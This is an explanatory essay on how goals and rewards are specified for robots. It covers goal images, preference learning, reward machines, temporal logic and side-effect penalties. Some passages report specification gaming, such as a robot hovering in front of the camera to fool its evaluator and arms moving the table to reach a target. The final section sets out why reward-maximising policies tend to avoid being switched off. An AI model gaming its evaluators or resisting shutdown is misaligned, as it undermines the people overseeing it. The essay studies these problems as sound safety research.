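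The robot started with about 80 goal images for each task. It learned to push a mug onto a white coaster in slightly over an hour, with 25 questions. It also learned to put a book on a shelf and to drape a cloth over a box without creases, each in under four hours and with fewer than 75 questions. For comparison, the researchers gave a robot a hand-written reward for moving its gripper to the right final position, and it moved the gripper there in a straight line, which does not drape the cloth. The gripper's final position described the task poorly, and a reward based on how the cloth looked was much better.

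These methods fix errors after the robot has found them. The retrained classifier gives low scores to the poses it wrongly accepted before, but it may still accept another wrong pose that the robot hasn't tried. A robot that keeps learning after the classifier's training ends could find that pose. Singh reports that the classifier's output correlated strongly with real success in the pushing task, which is good evidence for that task but does not rule out exceptions.

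The classifier can also rely on something the user's images happen to share. If the blinds were open in all 80, it can identify success by the brightness of the room. This is more likely if the blinds were closed during practice and the robot's attempts are added to the failures, because brightness then separates the two sets perfectly. Asking the user questions helps, because the user can label a dark image of a correctly placed mug as a success.

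Neither the classifier nor the person can judge what the camera does not show. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the human evaluator. A second camera would reveal this, but more cameras cannot show whether a lid is screwed on tightly.

### Pictures and words

People usually find it easier to give a robot an instruction than a photograph of the goal, especially if they would have to do the task first to take the photograph. For training, goal images are easier to get, because the last frame of any recording can serve as one, whereas someone has to write each instruction. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, by Myers, He and colleagues (2023), combined the two. Their method, GRIF, trains a policy on a large set of recordings, only some of which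 have written instructions. It uses the labelled recordings to learn similar codes for an instruction and the matching pair of first and last images, so a policy that has learned to reach goal images can also follow instructions. GRIF uses both images because an instruction such as "put the mug on the coaster" describes a change, while most of the last image shows things that stayed the same.

Language has since become the more common choice for judging a robot's work. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, survey networks that score how far a robot has got with a task. They list 23 works that specify the task in words, 7 that use goal images or similar visual references, and 6 that use a full demonstration. Words are easy to feed into existing vision-language models and work well for fairly simple tasks, but they often leave out physical details,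 such as how neatly to fold a shirt. Goal images include these details, but someone has to prepare the images, and they can mislead the network if the camera angle, the robot or the layout of the room changes.

In one of the simplest methods in the survey, the reward is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the word "true" when asked whether the task is complete. The method needs no goal images, training or labels. Zhang and colleagues caution that such a score roughly indicates how well the image fits the words and is not a calibrated measure of progress. The exploited classifier supports this caution, because a model that is accurate on ordinary photographs may still make mistakes on the strange images a robot produces while searching for reward.

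Measuring progress is also harder than recognising success. Two images of a half-finished task can look alike even though the robot has completed a necessary step in only one. Some methods therefore use a stretch of video instead of a single image. Others compare the images before and after an action to estimate whether it moved the task forwards or backwards, but small errors in these estimates can add up over a long task.

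Many methods learn from the order of frames in successful demonstrations, assuming that later frames are closer to completion. This assumption fails when the demonstrator has to undo a mistake. According to the survey, a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, and an accurate measure may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot. Success at the task is therefore only indirect evidence that the progress scores are accurate.

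### Goal images drawn by a network

If a network can draw the goal image from an instruction, the user can describe the goal in words and still give the robot the detail of a picture. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built by the company Physical Intelligence. Its policy, a network with about 5 billion adjustable weights, controls several kinds of robot. It receives recent camera images, an overall task such as "clean the kitchen", and a current step such as "open the fridge door", chosen by a person or by another network. A separate image model, based on a 14-billion-weight network for generating and editing pictures, takes the current view and the current step and draws what the robot's cameras should see when the step is finished.

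These pictures show the near future instead of the end of the task. An instruction to open the fridge doesn't specify how to hold the handle, but a picture from the wrist camera's viewpoint can show the gripper in place. The image model draws a new set whenever the step changes, or after four seconds if it hasn't. Drawing a set takes about 1.25 seconds on four powerful graphics processors, and the robot keeps moving meanwhile, using the previous set.

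Ai and colleagues trained the policy to imitate recordings, with no reward for matching a picture. Most of the subgoal pictures came from the recordings. For a given moment, the subgoal was either a frame from up to four seconds later or the last frame of the current step, and the policy learned to predict the actions the robot took next. This is the form of hindsight relabelling that Ghosh and colleagues used, with camera images as goals. Only a quarter of the training examples included subgoal pictures, partly because the policy learned much faster with them and partly so that it could also work without them. To prepare the policy for imperfect generated pictures, the researchers added examples in which the image model's picture replaced the real future frame.

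The drawings helped on some tasks more than others:

| Test | Effect of adding drawn subgoals |
|---|---|
| Unusual instructions, such as picking up "the object I would use to eat soup" | Better |
| Moving food from the microwave to the fridge, when the training data showed only the reverse | Critical for success |
| Folding laundry on a type of robot with no laundry in its training data | Better |
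| Using an air fryer or a toaster for the first time, with step-by-step instructions | Better |
| Short new tasks, such as wiping headphones or spinning a desk fan | About the same |

On the unfamiliar robot, the policy with drawings folded a shirt in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, also folding a shirt with that robot for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%. Ai and colleagues suggest that the image model can infer what a suitable grasp would look like on the new robot, and that the policy uses the picture as a hint. The 80% is the whole system's success rate, though, and the policy already had some success without drawings.

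The policy does not check whether it has matched a picture. The four-second timer replaces the picture whether or not the robot has reached the scene it shows, and the planning network or the person decides when to go on to the next step. Training involves no score to exploit, so the system avoids the exploited classifier's problem there, but it relies on something other than the policy to recognise when the task is finished.

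Ai and colleagues compared the policy with and without drawings but did not test it with deliberately wrong ones. Its training suggests that it could tolerate small errors. In the examples with drawn pictures, the correct actions still came from the recording, so the policy had to learn to choose them even when the picture was slightly wrong. It also usually has the written instruction, and each new drawing starts from the current camera view, so a blurred or misplaced object may be corrected a few seconds later.

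A plausible picture of the wrong result is more dangerous. For example, the instruction might be to put a cup in the left-hand cupboard, while the picture shows it in the right-hand one. The policy gets little practice with such conflicts in training, because the real future frames normally agree with the instruction. In some examples with pictures, the researchers also left out the written step, so that the policy learned to follow the picture without it. If the image model had misunderstood the instruction, redrawing would not help, because the model would probably draw the cup in the right-hand cupboard again.

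## Which behaviours have no goal state?

A robot that does a backflip ends up standing where it started, so a robot that never moved would also match a photograph of the finished task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do backflips without a goal state or a hand-written reward.

The robot was the Hopper, a single leg that moves by jumping. A person watched two clips of it, each between one and two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to give every moment of a clip a reward, so that the totals R₁ and R₂ for the two clips predicted the person's choice:

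P(first clip chosen) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have total rewards of 2 and 0, for example, the first has an 88% chance of being preferred. Meanwhile, the policy was trained on the network's rewards, and its attempts supplied new clips to compare.

After 900 comparisons between pairs of clips, the Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again. The comparisons took less than an hour, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* counts each as one bit of feedback. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result from videos, so they did not measure how reliably the method teaches a backflip.

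The reward network received only the current observation and action. This was enough because the Hopper's observation includes how fast it is turning, so the network could reward backward rotation in mid-air. A designer could also specify a goal state in which the Hopper is upside down, off the ground and rotating backwards. But this goal doesn't include a safe landing. If the attempt continued after success, the robot would have to land well to reach the goal again, but that requirement would come from the rules of the attempt, as with the block that comes to rest on its mark.

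A double backflip is harder to reward than a single one, because the robot looks much the same halfway through each rotation. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), a Hopper learned the double backflip from 300 human comparisons, using a reward network that takes earlier steps into account. It failed to learn the movement when the reward depended only on the current step.

### Same ending, different behaviour

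A goal state cannot express a task if two attempts can end in the same state and only one of them is acceptable. It also cannot express a task that never ends, or one in which some failures are better than others.

| Behaviour | Household example | What a final state misses |
|---|---|---|
| Doing things in order | Knock, then open the bedroom door | The door ends up open even if the robot didn't knock |
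| Repeating for ever | Patrol the house, checking each room in turn | There is no final state, and each round ends where it began |
| Keeping something true throughout | Keep one hand on the pram while locking the front door | The robot could let go and take hold again |
| Never passing through a region | Reach the kitchen without crossing the room where someone is asleep | The robot ends up in the kitchen by either route |
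| Moving gently | Help someone out of a chair slowly | The person ends up standing even if the robot jerked them upright |
| Trading one partial success against another | Clear the table and wash up, but if there is time for only one, clear the table | Doing either job alone counts as the same failure |

Rewarding each step can handle the last four. The designer can subtract points whenever the robot lets go of the pram, enters the bedroom or moves too fast, and can give more points for the table than for the dishes. But this brings back the weights that goal states were meant to avoid. If the penalty for entering the bedroom is too small, the robot will take the shortcut through it.

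Zhang and colleagues tried to teach avoidance without a penalty, using GCSL-NF, their imitation method with negative feedback. They put a circular danger zone in the middle of a map and placed all starting points and goals outside it. During training, they counted any action that led into the zone as a failure, whatever the goal. In tests without any safeguards, almost all versions of the method reached their goals accurately while avoiding the zone's inner core. Versions of HER with penalties either approached the goal but entered the core, or avoided the core only because they stayed far from the goal.

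Knocking and patrolling require memory. The robot is in front of the same closed door before and after a knock, so a policy that depends only on this state and always knocks in it will keep knocking forever. On patrol, a reward for being in the kitchen keeps the robot there, while a reward for entering it encourages the robot to step back and forth through the doorway.

### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

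A reward is called Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied which tasks such rewards can express when the numbers of states and actions are finite. They considered three ways to define a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should earn more than any other policy;
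- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in attempts of a fixed length.

All three can express more than a goal can. In a small grid with an exit and a fire, the task of reaching the exit quickly doesn't distinguish a robot that walks into the fire from one that stays at the start, but a ranking can put walking into the fire last. A ranking of trajectories can also give credit to a robot that fails to reach the exit but reaches a halfway point in time.

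Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of the three, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the robot must use each action in exactly one state. The same problem arises if a robot must serve tea to one of two guests and coffee to the other, in either order. If its state records only which guest it is serving, the designer can choose just four rewards: a for giving the first guest tea, b for giving the first guest coffee, and c and d for giving the same drinks to the second guest.

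| First guest | Second guest | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Coffee | Yes | a + d |
| Coffee | Tea | Yes | b + c |
| Tea | Tea | No | a + c |
| Coffee | Coffee | No | b + d |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So the acceptable totals can't both be higher than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer chooses. Discounting doesn't help, because it only multiplies c and d by γ.

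The designer can still get an acceptable result by rewarding tea for the first guest and coffee for the second. The proof rules out only a reward that accepts both this arrangement and its reverse and rejects everything else. This limit matters if the designer wants to let the robot choose, for example because the first guest might refuse tea.

These limits also apply to goal states. A goal reward is a Markov reward whose two possible values depend only on whether the next state passes the goal's test. If no Markov reward can express a task in a given environment, no goal state can either, however well the robot learns to reach it. But a Markov reward can express some tasks that a goal state can't, such as helping someone out of a chair slowly.

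Restricting the reward to two values also makes it harder to design. When any numbers are allowed, Abel and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities. This quickly finds a reward that produces the ranking a designer wants, or shows that none exists. If the reward must be 0 or 1 and depend only on the next state, choosing which states get a 1 amounts to choosing a goal. Deciding whether any such reward produces the desired ranking is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

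The researchers generated random sets of acceptable policies to find out how common inexpressible tasks are. They generated 200 sets for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. These results show that the problem is not confined to a few contrived examples, although random sets are a poor guide to how often people would want such tasks.

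One alternative is to give the robot several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that this can describe any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies under which the robot always takes the same action in a given state. The paper gives no algorithm for working out how to express a given set, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only a single number.

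### Adding history to the state

The tea problem disappears if the state also records what the first guest received. The designer can then reward the robot for giving the second guest a different drink. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes more generally that Abel and colleagues' limits apply to rewards that are Markov on a given set of states, and adding memory changes that set.

The same method turns a round of the patrol into a goal. Suppose the house has ten rooms and the state records, as "yes" or "no", whether the robot has visited each one. The goal is a state in which all ten entries are "yes", and the achieved-goal mapping φ copies these entries from the state. To make the robot repeat its patrol, a program can reset the entries to "no" after every round.

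The drawback is the number of states. Adding ten yes-or-no facts to the state multiplies the number of states by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a grid of 100 squares becomes 102,400 states. With four moves, Kaelbling's table for reaching every possible state would grow from 40,000 entries to about 42 billion. A neural network doesn't store a separate entry for each combination, but it still has to learn that the right move from the hall depends on which rooms the robot has already visited.

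Recording the robot's whole history is much worse, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With four possible moves, there are about 10³⁰ sequences of 50 moves. Abel and colleagues give this kind of growth as one reason to study Markov rewards, since a robot may be unable to learn a reward that depends on its whole history.

Memory also causes difficulties for the methods described earlier. A photograph of the hall cannot show whether the robot has been in the kitchen, so a goal image can't include the record of visited rooms. During a round, entries in this record change from "no" to "yes" and never back, so the robot cannot return to a state with fewer visited rooms. Blier and Ollivier's proof that hindsight relabelling is unbiased does not cover this case, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other.

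A designer can save a lot of memory by recording only what the task requires. If the robot may visit the ten rooms in any order and must record the order it takes, there are 9,864,101 possible records. If the task prescribes one order, the record only needs to contain the number of rooms completed, from 0 to 10.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small diagram of a task's stages. It tracks the current stage, moves to another when a specified event occurs, and determines the reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the example of a robot that must visit a coffee machine and then an office. In one attempt, the robot starts one square to the right of the coffee machine and two squares above the office. It moves left to the coffee machine, back to its starting square, and then down twice to the office.

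The robot's position alone doesn't determine the reward or the correct action in this task. The last move into the office earns a reward of 1 if the robot has been to the coffee machine and 0 if it hasn't. The policy has to take different actions in the starting square, going left the first time and down the second.

*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a version in which the robot must also avoid breaking decorations. Four stages are enough:

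| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | The robot reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | The robot reaches the office | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | The robot reaches the office | Finished | 1 |
| No coffee or has coffee | The robot breaks a decoration | Failed | 0 |

The robot learns values for each combination of its position and the current stage. It needs no values for "finished" and "failed", which end the attempt, so a grid of 100 squares with two other stages needs only 200 combinations. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that each stage summarises how much of the task the robot has completed, which makes the reward Markov again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) adds that standard learning algorithms can therefore handle tasks they otherwise couldn't. Ordinary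 reward machines give a fixed reward for each change of stage, so they cannot represent rewards that vary at random.

The designer also has to provide a way to detect events. In a simulator, a program can check whether the robot is at the coffee machine. A physical robot needs a detector, and a false detection would move the machine to the "has coffee" state and send the robot to the office with nothing to deliver.

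### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic expresses such tasks as formulas. It combines simple facts, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", with symbols for time. F means "at some point from now on", and G means "at every point from now on". With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", a patrol can be written as

GF kitchen ∧ GF hall ∧ G ¬bedroom

This reads "always eventually the kitchen, always eventually the hall, and always not the bedroom". The robot must always have a visit to the kitchen and a visit to the hall ahead of it, so it can never stop, and it must never enter the bedroom.

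Another symbol, U, means "until", so the formula ¬open U knock requires the door to stay shut until the robot knocks. G can also express keeping hold of the pram and, if the designer defines a speed limit, moving gently.

Partial successes are harder to express, because an attempt either satisfies a formula or doesn't. The designer could write one formula for clearing the table and another for washing up, but would still have to decide separately which is worth more. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that temporal logic and Markov rewards can each express some rankings of policies that the other cannot. Reward machines can also express some that Markov rewards cannot.

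### Following an unfamiliar formula

A goal-conditioned policy can accept a new position for a block without further training. Ideally, a robot could accept a new formula in the same way. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tests five methods that attempt this. The simulated tasks include moving between letters on a grid, driving between coloured zones, and moving a seven-jointed arm through coloured regions. The table compares success rates, in per cent, on formulas like those used in training and on new ones, many of which are longer.

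| Method | What the policy receives | Letters, familiar → new | Zones, familiar → new | Arm, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The unfinished part of the formula | 59 → 1 | 58 → 4 | 37 → 0 |
| RAD-embeddings | A learned code for an equivalent diagram of stages | 91 → 79 | 92 → 69 | 96 → 75 |
| GCRL-LTL | Subgoals from a planned sequence | 76 → 66 | 85 → 63 | 90 → 82 |
| DeepLTL | A learned code for a sequence of subgoals | 83 → 70 | 84 → 71 | 98 → 95 |
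| GenZ-LTL | Only the current subgoal | 98 → 94 | 98 → 96 | 100 → 100 |

LTL2Action, which has to interpret the structure of the formula, failed almost completely on new formulas. Guo and colleagues attribute such drops to training on a limited range of formulas, which does not prepare a policy for new structures and longer sequences. GenZ-LTL avoids much of this problem because its policy never receives the whole formula. A separate program keeps track of the formula and gives the policy one subgoal at a time, such as reaching the blue zone while avoiding the yellow one. A long formula becomes a series of short tasks that resemble those in training.

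GenZ-LTL's policy is close to an ordinary goal-conditioned policy, except that each goal comes with a list of places to avoid. The program that chooses the next subgoal holds the memory. The same four researchers developed GenZ-LTL and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence of its lead.

Endless tasks were harder for most of the methods. On patrols like the one above, but between coloured zones, GCRL-LTL entered a forbidden zone in 46% of attempts, DeepLTL in 34% and GenZ-LTL in 4%. Of the three, only GenZ-LTL explicitly represents safety rules in training. Even 4% is a problem for a rule that must hold for ever. If the robot has an independent 4% chance of breaking the rule in each stretch of patrol as long as a test attempt, it is more likely than not to have broken it after 17 stretches.

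The tests also left out much of what a household robot must do. The arm moved to regions or avoided them but never grasped anything, and the simulator supplied the facts that were true at each step. Guo and colleagues describe their environments as relatively abstract and say that adapting to facts absent from training is an open problem. A policy trained on kitchens and halls may therefore be able to follow a new formula about those rooms but not one that mentions a garage.

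## What does a robot do with everything the goal leaves out?

In 2018, a simulated robot arm trained with hindsight experience replay (HER) reportedly brought a block to its target by moving the table. Chopra reported this in issue 920 of the code repository for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks that included FetchPush-v0, the original version of the pushing task. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of programs that met their objectives in unintended ways, describes the case in one sentence, without a video, the training settings or the number of times the table moved. The entry could describe a learned habit or a single odd attempt.

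If the simulator left the table free to move, that would explain the report. In MuJoCo, the task's physics engine, an object stays fixed unless its designer gives it a joint, so the table could have moved only if it had a joint in version 0. It is unclear from the Farama Foundation's documentation whether it did. The documentation lists a fixed position for the robot's base but not for the table, and its list of changes starts at version 1.

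If the table did move, the arm did not violate the task specification. The target is a fixed point in the room, so sliding the table 10 cm also moves the block 10 cm relative to the target. The reward does not depend on the table's position, which is also missing from the 25 numbers in the state. A designer who wanted to penalise moving the table would first have to add its position to the state.

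Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, tells a story similar to Chopra's, which *Hands-On Artificial Intelligence for Beginners* repeats. A friend of his was training a simulated arm to reach a point above a table. The point was defined relative to the table, and the table wasn't anchored. The arm learned to hit the table so hard that the table fell over, bringing the target down next to the arm.

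### The price of a vase

A side effect is a change that the goal neither requires nor rules out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual example, in which a robot moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path. Suppose the robot can reach its goal in four steps by going through the vase or in six by going around it. With a reward of −1 for every step that ends short of the goal, the direct route earns −3 and the detour −5, so the robot learns to break the vase. It will go around only if the designer subtracts more than 2 for breaking the vase.

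The robot trades the penalty for breaking the vase against the penalty of 1 for each time step. If breaking the vase carries a penalty of 3, the robot spares it when the detour takes two extra steps and breaks it when the detour takes four. A much higher penalty can keep the robot from setting off at all. If the penalty is 1,000 and even the detour carries a 10% risk of knocking the vase over, setting off incurs a penalty of at least 100 on average, while staying put for a 50-step attempt incurs only 50. The penalty also protects only the vase. If there is a lamp on the same route, the designer has to think of it beforehand and give it a separate penalty.

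Other training methods reduce the incentive to hurry but don't protect the vase. If the robot receives 1 on arrival and the discount is 0.98, the direct route is worth 0.94 and the detour 0.90, so a penalty of about 0.04 for breaking the vase is enough to make the robot take the detour. Imitation with GCSL favours neither route, so the policy copies whichever was common in the robot's attempts. Relabelling doesn't help, because it counts even an attempt that smashed the vase as a success.

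A robot may have no reason to prefer a harmless choice over a harmful one, even when both take the same time. In *Learning to Rearrange with Physics-Inspired Risk Awareness*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2022) had a simulated wheeled robot push at least one of two boxes out of a circle. The boxes were the same shape and size and equally far from the robot, but one weighed 10 kg and the other 50 kg. When the reward depended only on success and collisions, the robot chose the heavy box about as often as the light one.

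Song and colleagues then lowered the reward for success according to the work done on the box, which for a straight push is μmgΔx, the friction coefficient times mass, gravitational acceleration and distance. The robot now clearly preferred the light box and succeeded about as often as before. In another task with a similar penalty, the robot learned to push a box mainly over the slippery part of a floor, where moving 10 kg by a metre takes 20 joules instead of 78. These penalties account for only one thing that the goals left out, physical effort. A robot trained this way would drag a light antique chair across the room rather than a heavy sandbag, because the penalty ignores the damage it might do to the chair.

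### Naming the whole state

A goal that specifies the complete state, with the robot across the room, the vase intact and everything else as it is now, rules out harmless changes as well as a broken vase. By the time the robot arrives, its battery has run down a little, the clock on the wall has moved on, and somebody may have sat down on the sofa. To match the goal exactly, the robot would have to recharge, remove the person from the sofa and reverse the passage of time, which is impossible.

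A tolerance helps only if the designer sets one for each part of the state, which again means deciding what matters. A designer who combines all the differences into a single distance makes that decision by accident. *A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) cites a case from HIRO, a hierarchical method whose subgoals are complete states. The robot often learned to reach the right position but ignored the rest of the state, such as its joint angles, because position dominated the distance. For example, if a robot is 8 m from its goal and eight of its joints are each off by 0.5 radians, position adds 64 to the squared distance and the joints add 2.

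Serris and colleagues also point out that users often don't want to specify a complete state. Someone who wants a robot at a certain spot usually doesn't care about its velocities or sensor readings, and may not know which values are possible there.

### Subgoals that block the next one

An incomplete goal can also keep the robot from reaching its next one. Suppose a plan takes a car along a corridor through a series of subgoals, each specifying a position but no direction. The car can reach one subgoal at an angle that makes the next turn impossible.

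Serris and colleagues tested this in simulation. A planner supplied a feasible series of subgoals, and the researchers used HER to train policies that received different parts of the plan. The table gives average success rates in per cent over 50 training runs, on starting points and goals chosen to be difficult.

| Task | Final goal only | Next subgoal only | Next two subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
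| Steer a car through a hallway | 86 | 20 | 100 |
| Roll a ball through a winding maze | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Move a cart while balancing a pole | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| Walk a humanoid to a spot | 0 | 0 | 46 |

The car moves at a constant speed and gets stuck if it hits a wall. In the central hallway, it has to prepare differently for a left turn and a right turn, but a policy that receives only the next point can't predict which turn is coming. The humanoid's state contains 348 numbers, but each subgoal specifies only its torso's horizontal position. When given one subgoal at a time, the humanoid could take such a wide step towards the first point that it couldn't continue.

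In the other two tasks, one subgoal was enough for success but led to worse behaviour. The ball reached its subgoals at high speed and bounced off the walls, taking 510 steps on average to finish instead of 335. The cart had learned to stop at its goal and stay there, so it slowed down before every subgoal.

The humanoid's success rate fell to 18% when the policy received the current subgoal and the third one, instead of the current and the second, and to 0% when it received the current subgoal and the final goal. Serris and colleagues found that the value estimates became less accurate as the second goal moved further away. A policy given the final goal can in theory prepare for everything on the way, but it has to learn from a value network that mostly reflects the first few subgoals.

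Separate household tasks can interfere with each other in the same way. A robot that puts a box down in front of the cupboard has met its goal, but somebody will have to move the box before putting the plates away.

### Two early warnings

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, described the problem for software agents that plan with logical formulas, as the STRIPS program did. An agent told to bring disk use below 90% might delete irreplaceable files. This plan is correct because the goal covers only disk space. They proposed adding two kinds of condition to a goal. "Dont-disturb" marks what the agent must leave as it found it, and "restore" marks what it may change along the way but should put back afterwards.

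A "dont-disturb" condition is a constraint, so the robot can't violate it to save time, as it could if breaking the vase only carried a penalty. But somebody still has to list everything worth protecting. Weld and Etzioni left the general definition of harm as an open question.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, argues that no such list would be complete. He imagines the Outcome Pump, a machine that repeatedly resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. A man whose mother is in a burning building asks the machine to get her far away from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and the blast throws her body clear. Yudkowsky argues that adding conditions to the wish would still leave out other things that matter, and that a wish is safe only if the machine already shares all of the wisher's values.

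The Outcome Pump can choose any physically possible event, but a robot can choose only among movements it has learned. An arm that pushes a block on a fixed table can do harm in only a few ways, and a designer can probably think of most of them. The argument is stronger for a robot that can open doors, use tools and move furniture. The argument also assumes that the machine will make any change that helps it reach the goal. A robot that avoids large changes might avoid much of the damage without knowing what people value.

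### Keeping other states within reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Avoiding Side Effects Using Relative Reachability*, took this approach. They penalise a robot for making other states harder to reach, so the designer doesn't have to list what needs protection. When actions have fixed results, the reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = cᴺ

where N is the number of steps on the quickest route from x to y, and c is a number between 0 and 1. Reachability is 1 if the robot is already in state y and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty compares the present state s with a baseline b, such as the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing:

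d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where the sum runs over all states y and |S| is the number of states. The robot's reward becomes r − β·d, and the designer chooses the weight β.

Suppose the robot can stand in ten places and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes 20 states. For simplicity, let c be 1, so that any reachable state counts fully. Breaking the vase makes the ten states with an intact vase permanently unreachable, so d is 10/20 = 0.5. If the robot incurs this penalty once, it will take the two-step detour whenever β is above 4. Moving a chair incurs no penalty, because the robot can move it back.

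If the robot has to break one vase to do its job, relative reachability still penalises it for breaking a second. A simpler method that penalised the robot only for making the baseline state unreachable would not, because the first breakage already does that. With two vases there are 40 states. The first breakage makes 20 of them unreachable and the second another 10, for penalties of 0.5 and 0.25. Each further breakage adds half the penalty of the last, however, so in a room with ten vases the tenth adds less than 0.001. The penalties shrink because the formula gives every state equal weight and each breakage leaves fewer states that the next can make unreachable, even though the owner might care most about the last vase.

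The choice of baseline also affects behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues studied this in small grid worlds where a conveyor belt moves objects whether or not the robot acts.

| Baseline | Unwanted behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | The robot takes sushi off the belt before a person can eat it, because eating it is irreversible |
| The state if the robot had never acted | The robot earns a reward for saving a vase from the belt, then puts it back to be broken, as it would have been anyway |
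| The state if the robot had only skipped its latest action | Neither of these |

In a later version of the paper, *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, combining the last baseline with the reachability penalty avoided all the unwanted behaviours the researchers tested for. Simpler baselines failed in at least one of the worlds.

This baseline can miss delayed damage. Suppose the robot leaves a door open and the wind later blows over a vase. The robot gets no penalty for opening the door, because it could still close it. It gets no penalty when the vase falls either, because skipping its latest action would not have saved the vase. A program can catch some of these cases by simulating what would happen over the following steps. Doing nothing also isn't always safe, for example when the robot is halfway across a room with a pan of boiling water.

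The calculation needs the distance between every pair of states, which is impossible to compute for a large task. Goal-conditioned value networks estimate these distances, so they could in principle supply them. But their estimates are least reliable for distant states and for goals the robot has never reached, and the penalty has to cover those as well.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses a method that avoids summing over all states. The method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an action for changing how much of some other, randomly generated reward the agent could earn. It was tested in large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells in a grid live and die by simple rules. With just one random reward, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, though it still caused some damage. This is better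 evidence than a test in a grid with one vase, but the worlds are still far simpler than a house.

### Working out what people want from how they left the room

Relative reachability gives the same importance to an intact vase and an undisturbed layer of dust. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tried to learn the difference from the room itself. If a fragile vase is still intact in a busy room, people have probably been walking around it on purpose. The robot therefore asks which wishes would best explain the state s₀ in which it finds the room:

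p(θ | s₀) ∝ p(θ) · Σ p(τ | θ)

Here θ is a list of numbers describing how much the person values each feature of the room, and p(θ) is how likely those values seemed beforehand. The sum runs over every possible past τ that ends in s₀. The method assumes that the person usually, but not always, acts according to these values.

The vase example shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose a woman crosses the room by one of the same two routes and chooses each with a probability proportional to e⁻ᶜᵒˢᵗ. If she doesn't care about the vase, the route through it has a cost of 4 and the route around it has a cost of 6, so she walks around it 12% of the time. If she cares, and breaking the vase adds 10 to the cost, she almost always walks around it. An intact vase after one crossing is about 8.4 times as likely if she cares. A robot that started with even odds should then be 89% sure that she cares,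 and 99.8% sure after three such crossings.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, reward learning by simulating the past (RLSP), combines these inferred wishes with the task that the designer specifies. In their grid worlds, the robot went around the vase and avoided a toy train that was running on its own. When it found apples in a basket, it inferred that the person wanted them there and went on collecting apples without being asked. In another room, it used a battery to keep the train running, as the person had done. A reachability penalty discourages this because the robot can't restore a used battery.

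RLSP failed to protect a vase that stood far from the person's usual route. That vase would be intact whether or not she cared about it, so its condition isn't evidence of whether she did. Relative reachability protects the vase because its penalty doesn't depend on evidence about anyone's values.

The inference also depends on the robot's assumptions about the person. A stack of unopened letters might be there because she wants it there, because she hasn't had time for it, or because it belongs to someone else. If the robot overestimates how long she has been in the room or how easily she could have moved the letters, it will mistake neglect for a preference. RLSP also needs a correct model of how the room changes and a list of features that includes whatever she cares about.

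Considering every possible past is practical only in a very small world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) therefore trained neural networks to work backwards from the present state to earlier states and actions. The method could reproduce a particular movement of a simulated robot from a single snapshot of a robot that was already good at it. Such a snapshot includes joint angles and velocities, which provide a lot of information about the movement. It is much harder to work out what many people did over several years from the state of a living room.

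### The off switch

Most goals also leave out whether the robot stays switched on. Suppose a robot can end up in any of ten final states, one of which is being off. If its goal is to end up in one particular state, nine of the ten possible goals require it to avoid being switched off.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) generalise this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. If any ten different rewards are assigned to the ten final states in every possible order, the off state receives the highest reward in exactly one tenth of the assignments. When the final state matters most, a policy that maximises reward will therefore avoid the off state in the other nine tenths. They define power as the average ability to achieve different goals, and prove similar results for a wide class of environments in which one choice leaves more options open than another. Being off prevents most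 other outcomes, so the argument holds without assuming any desire to survive.

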